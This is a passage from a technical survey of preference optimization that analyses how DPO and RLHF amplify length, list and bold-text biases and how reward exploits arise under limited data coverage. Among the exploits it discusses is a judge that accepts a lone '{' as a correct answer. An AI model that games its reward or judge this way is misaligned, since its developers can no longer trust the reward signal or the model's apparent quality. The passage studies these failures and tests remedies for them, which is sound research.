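*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a widely used open preference dataset. When only one of the two responses was formatted as a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. This preference is mild, and part of it may reflect better answers rather than the formatting. Even so, a policy trained on these labels can end up using lists in almost all its responses.

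Suppose that the whole preference is for the list itself, and that responses with and without lists are otherwise equally good. Under Bradley-Terry, a 65.5% win rate means a reward gap of $\log(0.655/0.345) \approx 0.64$. The optimum of the KL-penalized objective multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, up to a constant, so the odds of using a list change by

$$\frac{\text{odds after training}}{\text{odds before training}} = e^{0.64/\beta}$$

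With $\beta = 1$ the odds roughly double. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, they rise about 600-fold, and a policy that used lists in 27% of its responses would use them in more than 99%. The reward in this example matches the annotators' preferences exactly, so the exaggeration comes from the optimization. It applies to DPO as well as RLHF because the two have the same optimum. Real runs move in this direction but stop well before this point.

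*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) applies similar reasoning to responses that agree with the user. It concludes that optimization can amplify such a bias but not create it, so the bias must come from the learned reward. If raters favor responses that affirm their own stance, the learned reward will be higher for agreement.

### Length

Two standard datasets have a slight length bias, with preferred responses on average 5% longer than rejected ones in Anthropic's dialogue data and 8% longer in TL;DR. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov et al., 2024) trained Pythia 2.8B on each dataset with DPO and found that the models' answers were about twice as long as those in the data. Smaller values of $\beta$ gave longer answers.

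Most of the growth in answer length came early in training. On the dialogue data, answers were almost twice as long as the starting model's within the first 10% of an epoch. The win rate, with GPT-4 as judge, peaked at the same point, while length and KL divergence kept rising.

The team regressed the implicit reward on response length to see how a slight bias could have such a large effect. Length had little or no relationship with the reward on the dataset's own responses, but it explained 30–46% of the variance on the policy's answers. The labels therefore seem to have introduced a slight length bias, which training amplified until the policy's answers reached lengths that annotators had rarely judged.

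Rafailov and colleagues later ran the regression for several model sizes and checkpoints, using each model's own answers to held-out prompts:

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \hat\gamma\, |y| + \epsilon$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of the response and $\epsilon$ is whatever length doesn't explain. Length explained much more of the variance in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the two larger ones. At every size, it also explained more when the KL budget was tighter. They hypothesize that a model with little capacity or a tight KL budget relies on the simplest features that fit the labels. A tight budget still produces shorter answers, but length accounts for a larger share of what has changed. This would fit with length growing so early in training.

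However, some of this relationship follows from how the implicit reward is computed. The log-ratio of a response is a sum over its tokens, and in the policy's own samples each token adds a positive amount on average. Longer samples therefore tend to have a higher implicit reward even if the policy has not learned to prefer length. The doubling of answer length is stronger evidence of a learned preference than the regressions are.

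Park and colleagues' remedy was to subtract a penalty $\alpha|y|$ from the reward before deriving the DPO loss, which gives

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) + \alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|\big)\Big]$$

The extra terms weaken the update when the preferred response is longer, because they already account for part of the preference, and strengthen it when the preferred response is shorter. The penalized runs had win rates close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on TL;DR than ordinary DPO runs that produced answers of the same average length.

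But the penalty didn't fix the overoptimization that Rafailov and colleagues had seen in DPO, and at small divergences the penalized model did worse than the unpenalized one.

### Bold text and lists

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured how much biased data it takes to produce a format bias. They removed every example containing bold text or lists from UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by GPT-4. They then added a few pairs of responses that differed only in format, always marking the formatted one as preferred. They trained a Llama-3-8B reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 pairs per format that also differed only in format. An unbiased model should choose the formatted version about half the time.

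| Share of biased pairs added | Prefers bold, after adding bold pairs | Prefers lists, after adding list pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The base dataset had no more than 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs. That was enough to raise the model's preference for lists from about 50% to 71.5%. But these pairs were unusually effective training data because only format could explain their labels. In ordinary data, differences in format are mixed with differences in quality.

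The team then trained policies against a reward model with both biases, which scored bold text higher in 83% of test pairs and lists higher in 80%. The starting policy was a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B that hardly ever used bold. For offline DPO, they sampled five responses to each of 60,000 prompts, paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, and trained on all the pairs at once. Iterative DPO used the same prompts in three rounds of 20,000, with fresh samples each round, while PPO sampled throughout training.

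| Policy | Responses with bold | Responses with lists | AlpacaEval 2 win rate, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.37% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |

Bold text became about 11 times as common with offline DPO and about 73 times with iterative DPO. The first iterative round used 20,000 pairs and produced about as much bias as offline DPO did with 60,000, so the amount of data wasn't what limited the bias.

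A likely reason is that the offline pairs contained very little bold text. At a rate of 0.37%, spread evenly over the prompts, bold would have appeared in at least one of the five samples for fewer than 2% of prompts. Each iterative round makes bold more common, so the next round's pairs contain more of it. Lists were common from the start, which may be why offline DPO came within about two percentage points of PPO on them.

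This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training regime. Zhang and colleagues reset the reference policy after each iterative round, which let the iteratively trained policy move further from its starting point. That policy also improved more on AlpacaEval 2, but GPT-4 judges that benchmark, and GPT-4 Turbo chose the bold version in 89.5% of the team's own test pairs. Their "offline" data came from the starting policy. A dataset written by other models that use a lot of bold could teach a policy to use it much faster.

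Best-of-$n$ sampling had a smaller effect. The team tested it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already used bold in 42.8% of its responses and lists in 57.1%. Choosing the best of 256 responses with the doubly biased reward model raised these rates to 51.9% and 64.4%. Best-of-$n$ never trains on the responses it selects, so the bias cannot compound. However, these results are not directly comparable with the table because the starting policy was different.

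### The same biases in reward models

A reward model fitted to the same pairs as DPO learns the same biases and can exaggerate them. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote responses to increase one feature at a time: length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. They then compared the choices of preference models, including four reward models trained on Skywork, with the majority vote of three people on each pair. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for humans and +0.36 for a strong reward model.

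Jargon is a clear example of an exploit inherited from the preference dataset. When only one response in a training pair contained jargon, annotators chose it just 54.4% of the time, yet the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the jargon test pairs. The models preferred lists 89.5% of the time, but this is not such an exploit, because people preferred lists about as often when everything else was equal.

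Using a different reward model may not remove an exploit inherited from the preference dataset, because many reward models learn from the same data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that even state-of-the-art reward models have biases, including one towards the writing style of particular model families. Text from those families dominates the open preference datasets, so any reward model trained on these datasets probably has the same bias.

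Online training can amplify an inherited bias because the biased reward model keeps scoring new responses from the policy, including responses longer or more heavily formatted than any that annotators saw.

Developers can try to correct the reward model first. When Zhang and colleagues removed every pair with bold or lists, they lost 57% of their data and the resulting reward model was worse. They did better by training a model with two outputs, one for quality and one for format, and using only the quality score. This cut the preference for bold from 89.0% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53.0%, with little or no loss of accuracy on other comparisons.

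A penalty that corrects one bias can make other behavior worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. The responses got shorter, as intended, but they also expressed more confidence, and accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell. Confidence and accuracy did not change in runs without the penalty. The team interprets this as optimization moving from length to confidence. However, the penalty may have caused both changes directly, since hedging and reasoning take up words.

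Testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses would not have revealed this. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a set can distinguish a real correction from one that shifts the bias to another feature, even if the true reward of every response is known. Telling them apart requires optimizing a policy against the corrected reward and measuring its other behaviors as well as the one targeted by the correction. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to show that the bias had been removed rather than shifted.

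### Comparisons decided by chance

Preference labels can mislead even if annotators have good taste. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2025) studies errors that come from having too few comparisons of some responses. In what it calls Type I reward hacking, a poor, rarely compared response happens to win, and the policy learns to favor it. In Type II, a good, rarely compared response happens to lose, and a policy that often gave it before training learns to avoid it.

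Their proofs use an example with three responses, A, B and C. The policy gives each a score between 0 and 1, and its probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so no response can be more than $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely as another. The dataset has $N$ comparisons. Each one is between A and C with probability $1/N$, and otherwise between A and B.

For Type I, let A and B have a true reward of 1 and C a true reward of 0. The chance that C appears exactly once is $(1-1/N)^{N-1}$, which is never below $1/e$, or about 37%. Under Bradley-Terry, C then has a 27% chance of beating A. Therefore, in at least 9.9% of datasets, the only evidence about C is a win. Even if training gets the scores of A and B exactly right, the DPO loss keeps falling as C's score rises, and no other comparison in the data counters this, so C's score goes to its upper limit.

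For Type II, the rewards are reversed and C loses its single comparison, so its score goes to the lower limit. In both cases the reference policy was already the best one possible, and DPO makes it worse:

| | Probability of C before and after DPO | Average true reward before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Type I: C is bad but wins once | 15.5% → 33.3% | 0.84 → 0.67 |
| Type II: C is good but loses once | 57.6% → 33.3% | 0.58 → 0.33 |

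Rashidinejad and Tian prove that in problems of this kind DPO, IPO and SimPO (a variant of DPO that divides log-probabilities by length and drops the reference policy) all fail with at least this 9.9% probability. The loss in true reward is more than 0.15 for Type I and more than 0.1 for Type II, though the Type II result requires a mild restriction on IPO's settings. Raising $\beta$ doesn't help DPO, since it changes the steepness of DPO's loss function but not the direction of its slope. A small KL divergence doesn't rule out the failure either, since the final policies in the table are only about 0.10 and 0.12 nats from the reference.

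The result holds for any $N$ because the example makes C rarer as the dataset grows. With a fixed data source, enough comparisons would eventually correct the mistake, but a language model has so many possible responses that some kinds will always be rare. Most responses in a real dataset appear in only one pair. A network pools evidence from similar responses, which usually protects the policy, but the three-response example leaves this out. The propositions are therefore most relevant to unusual kinds of response that resemble few others in the data.

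Type II also requires a mismatch between the reference policy and the dataset, because C must be common in one and rare in the other. This can easily happen when other models wrote the dataset's responses.

### POWER-DL

Rashidinejad and Tian's remedy for Type I is POWER, a pessimistic method that trains the policy to do well under the least favorable reward that still fits the comparisons. In practice, POWER uses a DPO-like loss that divides log-probabilities by response length and adds a term that rewards the policy for reproducing preferred responses.

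In the Type I example, C's lucky win makes up only $1/N$ of the comparison loss, while the added term uses all $N$ winners, nearly all of them A or B. With 1,000 comparisons, a weight of 0.005 on that term is enough to recover the best policy. The added term doesn't help with Type II, because C never wins there and so gets no support from it.

For Type II they add dynamic labels, which turn POWER into POWER-DL. Each label $l$ starts at 1, meaning full trust, and moves at every step towards the value at which its pair would stop changing the policy. If every comparison of a pair had the same winner, the rule in their three-response setting is

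$$l_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)\, l_t + \gamma\, \sigma\big(\theta_t(y_w) - \theta_t(y_l)\big)$$

where $\theta_t$ is the policy's current score for a response and $\gamma$ controls how fast trust fades. Labels fade at a rate that doesn't depend on how often a pair occurs, but the policy learns faster from common pairs. A common pair therefore changes the policy before its label fades, while a rare one has little effect.

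The method was tested on Llama-3-8B models with two sets of prompts, using either existing responses or the model's own. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training data | DPO | SimPO | POWER | POWER-DL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, existing responses (about 7,000 pairs) | 18.5% | 25.4% | 29.6% | 31.5% |
| HelpSteer2 prompts, model's own responses | 40.9% | 43.2% | 43.5% | 47.2% |
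| UltraFeedback, existing responses (about 61,000 pairs) | 22.5% | 24.4% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
| UltraFeedback prompts, model's own responses | 44.2% | 43.2% | 46.9% | 49.0% |

POWER-DL scored highest in all four settings, and dynamic labels accounted for 2.0 to 3.6 points of its score. Its largest gain over DPO, 13 points, came with the small dataset of existing responses, where poor coverage should be most harmful. But with UltraFeedback, the gain was about the same whether the responses came from the model or from elsewhere, which is harder to explain by a mismatch between policy and data.

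These scores can't show how much of the gain came from fixing unlucky labels. The experiments don't count such labels, and some of the gain may have come from dividing by length, which also counters ordinary length bias. But SimPO divides by length too, and POWER beat it in three of the four settings, so length is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

### What a fixed dataset cannot pass on

Offline preference training cannot teach a model an exploit that is absent from the preference pairs and shares no features with the responses in them. For example, if the judge that accepted a lone "{" as a correct maths answer labels only full worked solutions, the labels give DPO no signal to favor "{" over any other unseen string. If the dataset also includes some "{" answers, the judge will mark many of them as preferred, and the model can learn the exploit directly. The model can also learn it before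 preference training, from examples in the fine-tuning data.

Extrapolation might still raise the probability of "{", but this would be an accident of training, unrelated to the judge's mistake.

Exploits that share no features with the data are hard to identify in advance. Zhang and colleagues' reward model still chose bold text in 57.5% of test pairs after they deleted all the bold examples. With 200 pairs, that is only about two standard errors above 50%, so it may be noise, or the model may have learned to reward something that bold text resembles.

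## What coverage theory proves about offline and online methods

A guarantee about a policy trained on preferences has to hold for responses outside the dataset as well as those in it. Coverage theory measures how much an error on the dataset's responses can grow on responses outside it. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, used it to prove that DPO needs better coverage than RLHF, and concluded that this explains why online methods are "less prone to problems such as reward hacking". The proofs support that conclusion for failures of extrapolation, but not for the other three routes to a bad response.

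"Online" here means RLHF with a frozen reward model, so the theorems don't involve any new labels.

The setup assumes that the reference policy wrote both responses in every pair and that annotators choose according to Bradley-Terry, with a true reward $r^*$ that stays between $-R$ and $R$. The value of a policy is the usual RLHF objective with the true reward in place of a learned one:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r^*(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

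### Global and local coverage

Global coverage holds with constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ if, for every possible policy $\pi$,

$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}}$$

"Every possible policy" includes, for each response, the policy that always gives that response. The condition therefore requires the reference policy to give each response with probability at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$. A language model rarely assigns a response zero probability, so a finite constant usually exists, but it is enormous. There are about $10^{235}$ possible responses of 50 tokens, so at least one must have a probability of $10^{-235}$ or less, which makes $C_{\text{glo}}$ at least $10^{235}$.

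Local KL-ball coverage asks for the same kind of bound, but only for policies close to the reference:

$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C_{\varepsilon_{\text{kl}}} \quad \text{for every } \pi \text{ with } \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) \le \varepsilon_{\text{kl}}$$

The local constant can't exceed the global one, because the condition applies to fewer policies. The local constant also stays finite when the reference policy never gives some responses, because any policy that does give them has infinite KL divergence and falls outside the ball.

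### How DPO can fit the data and still fail

Song and colleagues prove in Proposition 4.1 that if the reference policy never gives some response, DPO can produce a policy with a value of minus infinity, even if the implicit reward it learns is accurate on the reference policy's own responses.

The implicit reward, which here includes the term $\beta \log Z(x)$, is "accurate" if its average squared difference from $r^*$, over responses from the reference policy, is at most $\varepsilon$. This assumption favors DPO, because DPO's loss allows the implicit reward to be off by any constant.

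The proof needs only three responses. Suppose the reference policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ with probability 50% each and never gives $y_3$. To keep the numbers simple, let $y_1$ and $y_2$ both have a true reward of zero, so that the reference policy is already the best policy and $Z = 1$. Now take a policy whose implicit rewards for $y_1$ and $y_2$ are both too low by $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_i)}{0.5} = -\sqrt{\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi(y_i) = 0.5\, e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}$$

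The two probabilities no longer add up to one, and the remainder has to go to $y_3$:

$$\pi(y_3) = 1 - e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, an error of 0.01 moves about 10% of the probability to a response that appears in no comparison, and an error of 0.1 moves about 63%. Only the ratio of the error to $\beta$ matters, so at $\beta = 0.01$ an error of 0.01 moves about 63%. The mistake would not raise the DPO loss, because the gap between $y_1$ and $y_2$ is exactly right.

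The table gives the size of the leak at $\beta = 0.1$ and the KL divergence in both directions. In the last column, the reference policy produces $y_3$ once in a million responses instead of never.

| Error $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ | Probability of $y_3$ | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \Vert \pi)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi_{\text{ref}})$, $y_3$ never given | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \Vert \pi_{\text{ref}})$, $y_3$ one in a million |
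|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.5% | 0.1 | infinite | 1.0 |
| 0.03 | 25.9% | 0.3 | infinite | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 63.2% | 1.0 | infinite | 8.1 |

The value of minus infinity comes entirely from the KL term. The true reward is bounded, so if $y_3$ has a true reward of −1, the loss of true reward is only about 0.1 in the first row and about 0.63 in the last. The last column is more realistic, because a real language model gives almost every response some small probability. The value there is finite, but the leak is just as large. An error on $y_3$ hardly affects the average, since $y_3$ makes up only a millionth of it.

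The proposition shows only that accuracy on the data can't rule out such a policy. The evidence that training can find one is empirical, such as Rafailov and colleagues' 27-sequence test. Song and colleagues prove that the same result holds for IPO even when the policy minimizes the loss exactly, because IPO fixes the ratio of the probabilities of $y_1$ and $y_2$ but not their sum.

### What a bounded reward model changes

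DPO does have a guarantee if global coverage holds. Theorem 4.1 bounds the value it loses compared with the best policy $\pi^*$:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) = O\big(C_{\text{glo}} \sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)$$

The proof relies on the fact that a trained policy $\hat\pi$ is optimal for the reward $\hat r$ that it has learned, so $\pi^*$ can't beat it on that reward. Writing out the two objectives and cancelling the KL terms leaves

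$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\big[r^* - \hat r\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \hat\pi}\big[\hat r - r^*\big]$$

The first term measures how much the learned reward underrates the best policy's responses. The second measures how much it overrates the trained policy's own responses, as happens when a policy exploits its reward. Both terms are averages over responses that may be rare in the data, and the coverage constant converts the known error on the data into a bound on these averages.

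RLHF can do without global coverage if its reward model has bounded outputs, between $-R'$ and $R'$. This is a realistic assumption, because developers commonly clip or normalize rewards. Lemma 4.1 then limits how far the optimal policy can move. From the closed-form optimum, $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \hat r/\beta - \log Z$, and Jensen's inequality gives $\log Z \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r]/\beta$. Hence

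$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{RLHF}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{RLHF}}}[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r]}{\beta} \le \frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

The policy therefore stays inside a KL ball of that size, and local coverage is enough. Theorem 4.2 gives

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}) \le O\big(C_{\varepsilon_{\text{kl}}} \sqrt{\varepsilon}\big), \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{kl}} = \frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

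where $\varepsilon$ is now the reward model's average squared error. In the three-response example, RLHF never gives $y_3$, because multiplying a reference probability of zero by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ still gives zero.

The proof of this result doesn't use exploration. Responses with zero reference probability stay at zero under RLHF, including any good ones. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) nonetheless attributes the result to exploration, on the grounds that online methods generate their own data and so find good responses that the dataset lacks.

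A bound on the reward separates the two methods. DPO's implicit reward lacks this bound because it goes to infinity when the policy gives a response that the reference never gives. Without this difference, the separation can disappear. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) that online and offline training have the same optima, regardless of coverage, if the reward model can represent exactly the same rewards as the policy does implicitly.

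In the one-in-a-million version of the example, with an error of 0.01, the leaking policy gives $y_3$ an implicit reward of about 1.15. A separate reward model that gave $y_3$ the same score would make RLHF produce the same policy, and a bound of $R' = 2$ wouldn't prevent it. RLHF still has an advantage here because its reward model would have to overrate $y_3$ specifically, while DPO can leak probability to $y_3$ just by giving the other responses slightly too little.

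### How large the local constant is

With $R' = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, Lemma 4.1 allows a KL divergence of up to 20 nats. Best-of-$n$ sampling would have to choose among more than a billion responses to reach that divergence.

A ball of this size contains poorly covered policies, because making a rare response vastly more likely can add little to the KL divergence. Song and colleagues point out that the ratio for a response can be as large as $\exp(\varepsilon_{\text{kl}}/\pi(y \mid x))$. Suppose the rarest 50-token response has a reference probability of $10^{-235}$. A policy could produce that response about 3.7% of the time and stay within 20 nats, which makes the local constant about 4% of the global one. Both constants are then far too large for either bound to be informative.

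The bound becomes much tighter if it covers only policies that RLHF could produce. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy never changes any response's probability by more than a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. For rewards between −1 and 1, the factor is $e^{2/\beta}$, or about 485 million at $\beta = 0.1$. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) measures coverage more narrowly, only along a one-dimensional path between two reweighted versions of the starting model.

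Using this property, Wu and colleagues show that ordinary RLHF on a fixed dataset needs the data to cover only the reference policy. Song and colleagues had conjectured that covering only the optimal policy would not be enough. But the number of comparisons required grows exponentially with $1/\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, Wu and colleagues' formula gives about 80 billion comparisons, before the factors for accuracy and model complexity, whereas TL;DR has about 92,000. The proofs establish a difference between the methods, but they don't provide a usable guarantee for RLHF at common settings.

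### A small average error can hide an exploit

Theorem 4.2 assumes that the reward model is accurate on average over the reference policy's responses. Suppose one response in 10,000 is an exploit with a true reward of −1 and a reward-model score of +1, while all other responses have a true reward and a score of 0. The reward model's root-mean-square error is then only 0.02.

At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal RLHF policy gives the exploit 69% of the time. Its KL divergence from the reference is 5.7 nats, well below the limit of 20, so every assumption of the theorem holds. The theorem's bound on the lost value also holds, but it is far too loose to be useful. A policy that always gave the exploit would be 9.2 nats from the reference, so the local constant is at least 10,000. The bound is therefore at least $10{,}000 \times 0.02 = 200$, up to a constant factor, while the actual loss is about 1.3.

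*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same point about reward models in general: fitting the existing labels is not enough, because optimization moves the policy toward responses that were rare or absent in the data. Whether the reward is bounded also matters. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed that when rewards are unbounded and their errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an overestimate falls slowly as its size grows, some policies get arbitrarily high proxy reward with no more true reward than the starting model, even with a KL penalty. The reward models they tested seemed to have light-tailed errors, for which this result doesn't apply. But as the one-in-10,000 example shows, an exploit can take over even when the reward is bounded.

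### Forward and reverse KL

The penalty in RLHF is the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which averages over the current policy's responses. Estimating it requires sampling from the policy during training. The forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, averages over the reference policy's responses, so developers can estimate it from samples collected beforehand.

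This matters because the two divergences can differ greatly when a policy starts giving responses that the reference almost never gives. In the first row of the table above, the forward divergence is 0.1 nats and the reverse divergence is infinite. A developer who checked only the reference policy's responses would find each of them slightly less likely than before and could easily miss that 10% of the probability had gone to $y_3$. Sampling 64 responses from the policy would reveal the shift, because about six of them would be $y_3$. If $y_3$ had a probability of one in a million under the reference, each of those six would have a log-ratio of about 11.5.

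DPO doesn't guarantee a small forward divergence either. Song and colleagues prove this with an example in which one response has reference probability $1/n^4$ and an implicit reward that is too high by $n$. The average squared error is $1/n^2$, but the forward divergence grows roughly as $n/\beta$. With $n = 10$, $\beta = 0.1$ and equal true rewards, the root-mean-square error is 0.1 and the forward divergence is about 91 nats.

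### HyPO

If the missing reverse-KL penalty causes some of DPO's trouble, adding it should help. Song and colleagues tested this with hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term uses the fixed preference pairs, and the second uses fresh samples from the policy. These samples need no labels because the log-ratio depends only on the two language models. HyPO therefore changes the penalty without adding a reward model or new preferences. If the penalty keeps the policy within the same KL ball as RLHF, HyPO has the same guarantee as in Theorem 4.2.

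They trained Pythia models on TL;DR for one epoch with three random seeds. GPT-4 judged 600 summaries for each win rate. The table gives means, with standard deviations across seeds in brackets.

| Model | Method | Win rate | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% (2.5) | 44.9 (1.3) |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% (2.4) | 27.1 (2.3) |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% (0.4) | 69.0 (3.1) |
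| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% (1.9) | 49.0 (4.2) |

HyPO cut the divergence by 40% for the smaller model and 29% for the larger one, both far more than the variation between seeds. The gains in win rate, 4.3 and 6.1 points, are less certain, especially for the smaller model. HyPO also drifted less than DPO when training continued for five epochs.

This is fairly direct evidence that weak regularization accounts for part of DPO's decline, at least in small, older models. Weak regularization isn't the whole explanation, because HyPO's win rate was still below PPO's. Swamy and colleagues cite this remaining gap as one reason they call regularization only a contributing factor.

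A second experiment, on chat data with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, is harder to interpret because the HyPO run also had a length penalty. HyPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.7%, compared with 28.4% for DPO. The HyPO run took 18 hours and the DPO run took 3, mostly because sampling is slow.

### When DPO extrapolates correctly

Moving probability to unseen responses can improve a policy. If the best response is missing from the dataset, the policy can reach it only by extrapolating. Song and colleagues show how this can happen when responses share features.

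The paper's example again has three responses, now with two features each: $\phi(y_1) = [1, 0]$, $\phi(y_2) = [\tfrac12, \tfrac12]$ and $\phi(y_3) = [0, 1]$. The reward and the policy's scores are both linear in these features, and the reference policy produces each response with probability $\tfrac13$. The dataset compares only $y_1$ and $y_2$. The paper prints the reward weights as $[10, 1]$, which would make $y_3$ the worst response, but its conclusion requires $[1, 10]$. With those weights, the rewards of $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ are 1, 5.5 and 10.

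DPO learns from enough comparisons that $y_2$ is better than $y_1$ by 4.5. Moving from $y_2$ to $y_3$ changes the features by the same amount in the same direction, so the linear model correctly predicts another gain of 4.5. At $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives $y_3$ 98.9% of the time. The preferred response in the dataset, $y_2$, falls from 33% to 1.1%, and $y_1$ almost disappears. This is severe likelihood displacement by the usual measure, even though the probability has moved to the best response, which was not in the dataset.

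A simulation with 100 responses and 16 features gave the same result. The data covered 50 responses but left out the best one. Both DPO and online RL made that best response more likely, while the preferred responses became less likely. When Song and colleagues replaced the shared features with an independent score for each response, DPO increased the average probability of the unseen responses regardless of their quality.

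Correct extrapolation depends on the true reward continuing to follow the pattern in the data. Suppose $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ are a short, a medium and a very long answer, and quality peaks at medium length. The dataset would look the same, and DPO would again give $y_3$ 98.9% of the time, but wrongly. A reward model with the same features would make the same mistake, so RLHF would too. In the published version of the paper, Song and colleagues note that correct extrapolation is not guaranteed even when the reward is linear. A small learning error could favor a response in the dataset that closely resembles the best one, although that would do little harm.

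### What the theorems leave out

The theorems describe policies that exactly optimize their learned reward, which real training may not produce. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that policy-gradient training with a KL penalty can make the best responses exponentially rarer during training, even with exact gradients and good coverage at the start. The penalty has to be weak for the policy to improve much, but a weak penalty pulls the policy back only after it has lost most of its coverage.

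The theorems also assume that learning succeeds on the data, which requires models that can represent the right answer. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and finds that either method can win. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy can't represent the best policy, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and sampling online doesn't let DPO close any gap. If the reverse is true, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. A small reward model paired with a large policy could therefore reverse the ranking that coverage theory suggests.

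Another simplification is that the reference policy generated the dataset. If other models generated it, coverage depends on the ratio of the policy's probabilities to theirs, and staying close to the reference no longer ensures staying close to the data. The theorems also treat coverage as fixed, but *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyzes how it can improve from round to round in iterative training.

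Coverage theory's most important omission for reward exploits is sampling. Its theorems compare ideal optima, which are the same whether or not a training run ever samples the overrated response. The theory therefore cannot predict that a run will find an exploit, and it does not account for the many exploits that a run is too short to reach.

### Which exploits the separation applies to

Song and colleagues' claim about reward hacking holds best for extrapolation. DPO can raise the probability of a response that appears in no comparison, and nothing in its loss opposes this. Online training samples such a response once it becomes common, and the reverse-KL penalty then penalizes it. The mathematical separation between the two methods is complete only when the reference policy gives the response zero probability. If the response is just very rare, the protection from online training also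 depends on the reward model not overrating it.

The separation doesn't apply to exploits inherited from the preference data. The theorems define $r^*$ as the reward that explains the annotators' choices, so if annotators favor lists, lists have a higher "true" reward. Better coverage would bring both DPO and RLHF closer to the optimum for those biased preferences.

The separation also doesn't show that online training is safer from exploits found by trial. Unlike offline DPO, an online policy can discover that a judge accepts a lone "{", and the KL bound is easily loose enough for the policy to repeat the exploit. Song and colleagues' comparison leaves out this added risk because it assumes that DPO and the reward model have the same average error on the same data.

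The setup does not cover exploits that require acting in an environment. Song and colleagues treat a whole response as one action, which is reasonable when each new token only extends the text. But a coding agent's next step also depends on what its programs return, and its reward may come from a test suite, which is not trained on comparisons.

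## Offline methods that penalize poorly covered responses

DPO and RLHF optimize an estimated reward as though the estimate were equally accurate for every response. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning have long favored pessimism instead, which means lowering the estimated reward of responses with little data before optimizing it. Since 2024, several teams have built this idea into DPO and proved that the resulting methods need much less coverage.

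### Pessimism and single-policy concentrability

Suppose one response has 1,000 noisy ratings averaging 0.70, give or take 0.03, and another has four ratings averaging 0.90, give or take 0.45. A method that compares only the averages picks the second response. A pessimistic method compares the lower ends of the two ranges, 0.67 and 0.45, and picks the first response.

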